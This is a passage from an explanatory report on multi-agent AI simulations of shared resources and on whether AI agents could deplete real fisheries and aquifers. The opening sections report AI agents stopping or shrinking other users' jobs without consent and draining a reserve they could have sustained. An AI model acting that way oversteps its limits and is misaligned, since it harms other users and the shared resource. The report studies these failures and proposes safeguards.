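In each group order or booking scenario, one user made a special request, and the single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

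Most of these failures were not overharvesting. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Other agents used the budget on jobs that never finished. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Alibaba's Qwen model did take from others, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, but those runs usually scored higher. Nothing in these tasks regrows either, so *Worse Together* provides evidence about poor coordination but little about depletion.

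Communication helped Opus 5 teams in the computing task, where they achieved 30% of the possible value with messages and 7% without. But in the clinic task, where agents could also read shared notes, teams did better without messages (81%) than with them (70%). In the booking task, agents almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often acted before the message arrived.

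In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told some groups of GovSim agents that they liked, trusted or listened to one another, and told other groups that they did not. Groups with positive relations generally managed the fishery better than groups with negative ones. Whether they also did better than groups given no such instruction depended on the model.

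### Which fixes worked

The largest and most reliable improvements came from rules that researchers imposed.

| Change | Who introduced it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict booking instructions in the clinic (Opus 5) | Researchers | 71% | 95% |
| A lead agent, a priority order and a cut-off in the code queue (Opus 5) | Researchers | 81% | 97% |
| Laws in a fishery with plentiful fish | The agents, by vote | 52.5% | 75.0% |
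| Laws in a fishery with too few fish | The agents, by vote | 0% | 2.5% |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results support the hopeful view only under certain conditions. Capable models can often sustain a resource in small groups of equals when there is enough for everyone. If someone outside the group sets sensible rules, separate agents can outperform a single agent that serves everyone, as they did in the clinic and the code queue.

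The pessimistic view fits better when the resource is scarce, the group is large and anonymous, or one agent can take whatever the others leave. Better reasoning sometimes helped under scarcity, but it did not protect a group from a greedy king. The strongest models in these studies, such as Opus 5, were tested only on budgets and calendars. The experiments with regrowing resources used older or smaller models, so their results may well underestimate what the best agents of late 2026 can do.

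### Why collapse is permanent in these simulations

In most of these experiments, the programmer decided in advance that a collapse would be permanent. None of them shows that AI agents cause a collapse that continues after they stop harvesting.

| Simulation | What happens at the bottom | Can the resource recover? |
|---|---|---|
| GovSim | Below 5 tonnes, nobody can catch anything again | No |
| Borah | If less than $12 remains, the pool goes to zero | No |
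| Rehm | A collapse ends the run | No |
| Willis and colleagues | The stock stays at zero once it gets there | Yes, from any level above zero |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Refilling stops at zero, but the run continues | Yes, if agents put energy back |

GovSim has a very sharp threshold. If nobody fishes, a lake with 6 tonnes of fish fills up again in five months, while a lake with 4 tonnes never recovers. In real fish stocks, depensation would appear as slower growth or a gradual decline, which agents could try to notice and reverse.

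The energy reserve comes closest to a test of recovery. Each household could have done without it by switching off 2.75 of its 3 kWh of flexible demand. If each had also put in 1 kWh, the logistic equation implies the reserve would have been about half full again after roughly six rounds. The groups never restored it. Grok's groups had about ten rounds left on average when the reserve ran out, but GPT's had only about four, which was probably too few. The agents also kept drawing on whatever came in, and nobody tested what would happen if they had to stop.

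That study also warned agents that leaving the reserve below its "safe floor" would reduce its future capacity, but did not tell them the floor's level. By the end, groups facing the slowest refill had lost an average of 8% to 12% of their reserve's capacity. This resembles the compaction of an aquifer, except that the lost capacity could slowly return with lighter use. None of the studies described here compares agents that know where such a threshold lies with agents that do not.

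Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also point to older research in which agents learn to harvest by trial and error. In one well-known game, simple agents gather apples that grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and not at all once a patch is bare. Every new game starts with full patches, so the agents can learn from their mistakes even if they strip the patches thousands of times during training, which no real fishery would survive.

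### An experiment that would test recovery

An easy first test would start GovSim's lake at 10 tonnes of fish and change nothing else. If the agents stopped fishing for four months, the lake would fill, and they could then catch 50 tonnes a month for the remaining eight months, or 400 tonnes. If they instead caught half the stock every month from the start, which is the most they could take without shrinking it, they would catch 5 tonnes a month, or only 60 over the year. Both groups would count as having survived, so researchers would need to compare the total catch and the size of the stock.

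A fuller experiment would need slower growth and longer runs. With a growth rate (r) of 0.2 a round, a stock at 1% of its carrying capacity reaches only 10% after 12 rounds with no fishing. A 12-round run would make ordinary slow growth look like a failure to recover, so 60 rounds or more would be safer.

Half the runs could have a threshold at, say, 5% of carrying capacity. Only some groups would know the threshold. Agents would see noisy survey results or catch rates instead of the true stock, because similar errors misled the managers of northern cod.

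After a collapse, the researchers would close the fishery in some runs and let the agents decide whether to stop fishing in others. They would also calculate how the same stock would have grown without fishing. The equations alone determine whether the stock recovers during an enforced closure, so those runs serve only as a control. The useful findings would be how often agents cross the threshold, whether they stop fishing on their own, and how soon they start again.

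If the stock recovered under an enforced closure but not when agents decided whether to harvest, continued harvesting would be the cause of the failure to recover. If it shrank in both cases, the agents would have acted too late. And if groups that knew the threshold stayed above it while the others fell below it, better monitoring would probably help more than making agents more cooperative.

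## Whether AI agents could deplete real shared resources for good

In most of those simulations, an agent harvests by naming an amount. In a real fishery or aquifer, somebody needs a boat or a pump, so the results don't carry over directly. Agents might still find the remaining fish or water faster than people do, make the same choices at the same time because they run on the same models, and, as people have often done without AI, move to the next unprotected resource before anyone writes rules for it.

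### Fisheries that grew faster than the rules

Fisheries researchers call harvesters who move on in this way "roving bandits", a phrase from the economist Mancur Olson. UMaine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries* applies it to long-distance harvesters and distant markets, which have no local stake in a resource and so no reason to conserve it. Berkes, Hughes and colleagues argued in *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* (2006) that such harvesting can deplete stocks faster than regulators can respond. The result is serial depletion, in which harvesters use up one stock after another while the market stays supplied.

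Maine's sea urchins are a well-documented case of depletion. Japan's urchin fishery had collapsed in the 1970s, and Japanese buyers reached Maine in 1987, when the state had no rules for urchins. The blog post *Marine resources and property rights* (2006) quotes the Berkes paper, which describes a rapid depletion and warns that a small, local stock may vanish before anyone notices the problem. Maine later let harvesters help manage the fishery, but the stock still collapsed. Johnson (2013) blames rules that covered areas much larger than the patches in which urchins live. Every patch was in effect open to anyone, and fishers removed the patches one by one.

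Sea cucumbers, which sell for high prices in Asia, were also depleted across much of the world. Anderson, Flemming and colleagues (2011), in *Serial exploitation of global sea cucumber fisheries*, estimated that a fishery that began in 1960 took about 34 years to reach its peak catch, while one that began in 1990 took about six. Catches then typically fell almost as fast as they had risen. The estimates probably exaggerate the acceleration somewhat, because the data ended in 2006 and the analysis left out fisheries that were still expanding, so a fishery from 1990 could count only if it peaked within 16 years. But some fisheries were certainly depleted quickly. Egypt's began in 1998, the Red Sea authorities banned it in 2000, and illegal fishing and a brief reopening had finished off the stocks by 2003.

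The trade then spread to other countries. According to *Contagious Exploitation of Marine Resources*, the number of countries supplying sea cucumbers through Hong Kong grew from 35 to 83 between 1996 and 2011. *Sea cucumbers in a pickle* attributes this kind of spread to prices, which tend to rise when a local fishery runs out and attract new suppliers elsewhere.

Sea cucumbers may also be more likely than cod to stay depleted after harvesting stops. They release eggs and sperm into the water, so fertilisation can fail when the adults are far apart, which would be an Allee effect. Anderson and colleagues cite South Pacific pearl oysters, which spawn in the same way and had not recovered 50 to 100 years after people depleted them.

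An AI agent could speed up this kind of depletion without taking part in the fishing. A seafood buyer's agent that monitored prices and satellite images might find a new source and hire local crews within days, a search that used to take traders months. Nobody has documented such a case. But market demand drove much of the depletion in Maine, so agents that buy seafood may deserve as much attention as agents that help catch it.

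### How speed uses up the margin for error

Suppose that a stock of 60 units has a threshold at 20 and regrows by 6 units a year. Real regrowth changes with the size of the stock, but holding it constant keeps the arithmetic simple:

years to reach the threshold = (60 − 20) / (harvest − 6)

| Harvest a year | Years to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| 14 | 5 |
| 16.1 (15% more) | 4 |
| 28 (twice as much) | 1.8 |
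| 46 | 1 |

With a harvest of 14, yearly surveys would show 52 units, then 44, then 36, and managers would have time to react. With a harvest of 46, the stock would already be at its threshold by the first survey, before managers could use the result to adjust the quota.

A rule that closes the fishery at a set stock size has to allow for the harvest that continues while managers find out and act:

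closure level = threshold + (harvest − regrowth) × delay

If surveys are a year apart and boats take another year to stop, the delay can be two years. With that delay, a fishery harvesting 14 units a year should close when the stock falls to 36 units. At a harvest of 46, the formula gives a closure level of 100 units, which is more than the whole stock, so no closure rule would work. Managers would have to keep the harvest below 26 a year from the start. If they could instead count the catch as it came in and stop the boats within two months, closing at 26.7 units would be enough even at a harvest of 46.

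Survey errors again raise the level at which managers would need to close the fishery. If the stock is only about 60% of the estimate, as northern cod turned out to be in 1986, they would need to close it when the survey showed 44 units, because the actual stock would be 26.7.

A fish stock may not have a threshold below which it can't recover. If it doesn't, the stock will recover once fishing stops, though regrowth after a fast harvest still takes many years.

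### When every boat follows the same forecast

If 100 skippers choose independently among ten fishing grounds, each ground gets about ten boats and rarely more than 20. If they all follow the same forecast, all 100 may go to one ground. Such crowding matters little for a single well-mixed stock, but it could empty a patch of urchins before anyone measured the damage.

Agents that run the same software also share its mistakes. If 100 operators independently estimate a stock and each is typically off by 30%, their average is typically off by only about 3%. If they all use one model, the average is typically off by the full 30%. The northern cod fishery had this problem without AI, because one official assessment guided the quotas for the whole fleet.

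Boats may not crowd together for long, because they earn less on crowded grounds and a good forecasting service would learn to spread its customers out. Skippers have always watched and followed each other, but researchers could use vessel-tracking data to check whether AI makes the crowding worse.

### What AI does at sea and on farms

Fleets already use AI to find fish, most clearly in tropical tuna fisheries. Gómez-Ullate, Torres-Barrán and Gavira-O'Neill (2023), in *Tun-AI*, report that 36% of the tropical tuna catch relies on drifting devices that attract fish and carry buoys with echosounders. The buoys report where they are and how much tuna is below them. The developers' project page, also called *Tun-AI*, describes software trained on 20 years of catch data to estimate from the raw echoes whether tuna are present, a job that often needed an expert biologist. Satlink, which makes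 such buoys, wanted the software for a fleet of thousands of vessels. The trade publication FiskerForum describes another supplier's tools, which recommend fishing areas and routes.

Russia's state fisheries agency is testing Lotsiya, an AI service for finding Pacific cod, pollock, herring, saury and sardine, according to ПРАЙМ's *Росрыболовство разработало систему для поиска рыб с помощью ИИ* (2026). The service combines satellite and ocean data with records of catches and fleet activity, and its stated purpose is to cut the time and cost of searching.

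All these tools advise a crew, which still decides whether and how much to fish. Their effect on catches is poorly documented. The headline of *AI海上找鱼提升产量15%* (2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster 凤凰卫视, gives an increase of 15%, but the figure means little without a baseline. If catches did rise by 15%, the threshold in the example would be reached in four years instead of five. The one-year collapse would require a much larger increase, to more than three times the original harvest.

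Under an enforced quota, a boat that finds fish faster finishes its season sooner. Without a quota, better search lowers the stock size at which fishing stops being profitable. A boat that catches 15% more from the same stock can cover its running costs from a stock 13% smaller. Better search could also worsen hyperstability, in which catch rates stay high while the stock shrinks.

Irrigation comes closer to automated harvesting. Some commercial controllers use soil sensors and weather forecasts to open and close valves by themselves, though a farmer still chooses the crop and the goal. These controllers may not save groundwater. The economists Lisa Pfeiffer and C.-Y. Cynthia Lin found in 2014 that farmers in Kansas pumped more after they switched to more efficient nozzles, partly because they planted crops that need more water. The nozzles did not use AI, but a controller that wastes less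 water gives farmers the same incentive to pump more.

AI has advanced least in setting harvest policy. Researchers have used programs that learn by trial and error to design catch rules for simulated fisheries. Officials still generally set real quotas, including the one for northern cod.

### When AI only adds to demand

AI can also help deplete a resource when no agent decides how much to harvest. Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, and some of that water comes from wells. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres, including those not used for AI, directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023. The total is probably higher now because so many more have been built. The 2023 amount would irrigate about 6,600 hectares of almonds at a metre of water a year, and California has more than 500,000 hectares of them.

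Data centres can use a large share of a city's water even if their share of national use is small. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. In a drought, even a fairly small user could push an aquifer to a new low and compact its clay. The power plants that supply data centres also use water, often from rivers far away.

A data centre's water use can be managed like that of any other large user, through measures such as meters, permits and cooling systems that use less water. Making AI agents behave better would not reduce it.

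Heavy use by AI does not always deplete a shared resource for good, and web servers are one example. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs that collect data for AI models. Such traffic can make a site slow or unreachable for everyone, but the server works normally again when the requests stop.

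### What limits an agent's harvest

The main reason to doubt that AI agents could deplete a real fishery or aquifer for good is that boats, fuel, licences and pumps limit the harvest, whatever an agent decides. To raise the harvest in the example from 14 to 46, a fleet would have to more than triple either its number of boats or the catch per boat.

People also caused the known collapses without AI, often with simple equipment. Many sea cucumber fishers wade or snorkel and pick the animals up by hand. Better search would add little in shallow water, where anyone can already find them.

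This argument is strong for a large stock and weaker for a small one. A fleet big enough to deplete northern cod would take years to build, but one big enough to deplete a bay of urchins might already exist and only need to sail there. The world has about 4.9 million fishing vessels, according to Welch (2024). Wells can't move between aquifers, although investors can still move their money to a valley with weaker rules.

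The same technology can also help the people who protect a resource. Several projects were under way in 2026:

- Global Fishing Watch's *A Research Roadmap* (2026) describes experimental AI agents that look for suspicious vessels near marine reserves, such as ships that switch off their transponders. Human analysts review every result.
- Skylight's *Ai2 and Global Fishing Watch unite* announces a joint effort to build more such agents, including Shippy, which answers questions about a vessel's history. People would still decide how to act.
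- National Fisherman's *AFSC researchers use AI to do more with less* (2026) reports that US government scientists in Alaska use AI to improve fish surveys.

Some of these tools have practical results. Skylight says that its vessel detections supported the investigation behind Panama's largest seizure of illegal fishing boats or catch inside a marine protected area. The Nature Conservancy reports that a prototype for counting the catch on board from video cut the review from months to minutes, and that its counts differed from those of expert reviewers by 6%. In the timing example, a closure rule can work only with the faster review.

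Monitoring mistakes can also do harm. Ai2's *What building Shippy taught us about building agents* (2026) points out that a wrong answer could send a patrol vessel miles in the wrong direction. A larger problem is that current monitoring misses most small-scale boats, according to Global Fishing Watch, and these boats bring in about a third of the world's catch. Many urchin and sea cucumber fisheries are small-scale, so the tools are weakest where serial depletion has been worst.

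### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether search time or equipment limits the catch. Tuna boats spend a lot of time looking for fish, so a better forecast could raise their catch considerably. Comparing similar boats with and without forecasting software, in a fishery without a binding quota, would measure the effect.

The two sides also disagree about whether regulation can speed up as much as harvesting. Optimists cite the new monitoring tools, but faster estimates would not have saved the northern cod after 1989, because ministers kept setting quotas above the scientific target.

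If most stocks have no threshold past which they can't recover, fast harvesting mainly delays recovery for a long time, and the evidence from fish tends to support this. The clay in aquifers does have such a threshold, and animals that spawn the way sea cucumbers do may well have one. The case that AI agents could cause permanent depletion is therefore stronger for aquifers and shellfish than for cod.

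Nobody knows how much authority people will give to agents, either. The simulated agents of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues drained a reserve that they could have sustained, and no person was there to reject their decisions. A tuna captain can ignore an agent's bad advice, but that safeguard disappears if owners let agents hire boats, run pumps and sign contracts without approval.

On present evidence, AI agents are most likely to contribute to the lasting collapse of a small, valuable, unregulated stock of animals that hardly move. They are much less likely to do so in a fishery with an enforced quota and good catch records.

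### Safeguards for automated harvesting

The mechanisms that kept cod and aquifers depleted suggest different precautions.

| What can prolong the depletion | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Harvesting continues after a closure | Permission to harvest that expires when the season closes, and a catch limit that includes bycatch and recreational fishing |
| A small population suppresses its own growth | Automatic closure well above any suspected threshold |
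| The environment changes | Limits that fall automatically when food becomes scarce or conditions worsen |
| The stock grows slowly | Reopening at a set stock size, not on a set date |
| Catch rates hide the decline | Surveys that do not depend on where the agents choose to fish |
| Clay compacts | Pumps that stop before the water reaches a new low, with satellite checks on sinking land |
| Owners have paid for too many boats or wells | A cap on boats and wells before a boom, and quotas that fall by the same rule that raises them |
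| Harvesters move to a new stock | No commercial harvest of a new species or area until it has a limit |

A fishery usually grows first and the rules follow, an order that the last row reverses. According to the Berkes excerpts, too, "restraining institutions must be in place before the resource is at risk". Limits should also match the scale of the resource. A statewide limit would not have protected Maine's separate urchin patches, and an agent that can compare every patch would find the richest one sooner.

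Mayotte, a French island in the Indian Ocean, shows that closing a fishery early can work. *Lessons for resource conservation from two contrasting small-scale fisheries* (Eriksson, de la Torre-Castro and colleagues, 2015) compared its sea cucumbers with Zanzibar's. Managers in Mayotte closed the fishery in 2004, before stocks reached what the researchers considered critical thresholds, while fishers in Zanzibar fished harder as their stocks declined. In later surveys, the sea cucumbers at an average site were worth $65.70 in Mayotte and $2.20 in Zanzibar. The closure explains only part of this difference, because Mayotte had about 85 sea cucumber fishers and Zanzibar about 1,000. But a small protected area in Zanzibar had $50.50 worth, which suggests that protection matters a great deal.

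The comparison also shows why a closure rule needs money to replace lost income. Zanzibar's fishers depended on the income from fishing and kept fishing. An agent can stop as soon as a rule requires it, but its owner may have loan payments to make and can switch the agent off and fish anyway.

For the same reason, the limit should be enforced from outside the agent as well as included in its instructions. A meter that shuts off a pump works whichever program runs the pump, and a port can refuse fish above the quota whichever program runs the boat. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) gives this some support. In its simulation of farming and fishing in Central Asia's Amu Darya basin, telling AI agents to be altruistic did not sustain both activities, but a tax on heavy water use did. However, a mathematical solver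 chose the farmers' strategies in the tax version.

Import checks could slow a roving buyer even where local enforcement is weak. Hong Kong received 58% of the world's recorded sea cucumber imports in 2006, so its customs records could reveal a new fishery within months of the first shipment. If importers had to show that each shipment came from a stock with a catch limit, an agent would gain little by being first to find a stock without one. Smuggling would remain a problem, since reported imports of sea cucumbers in 2006 were 2.3 times reported exports.
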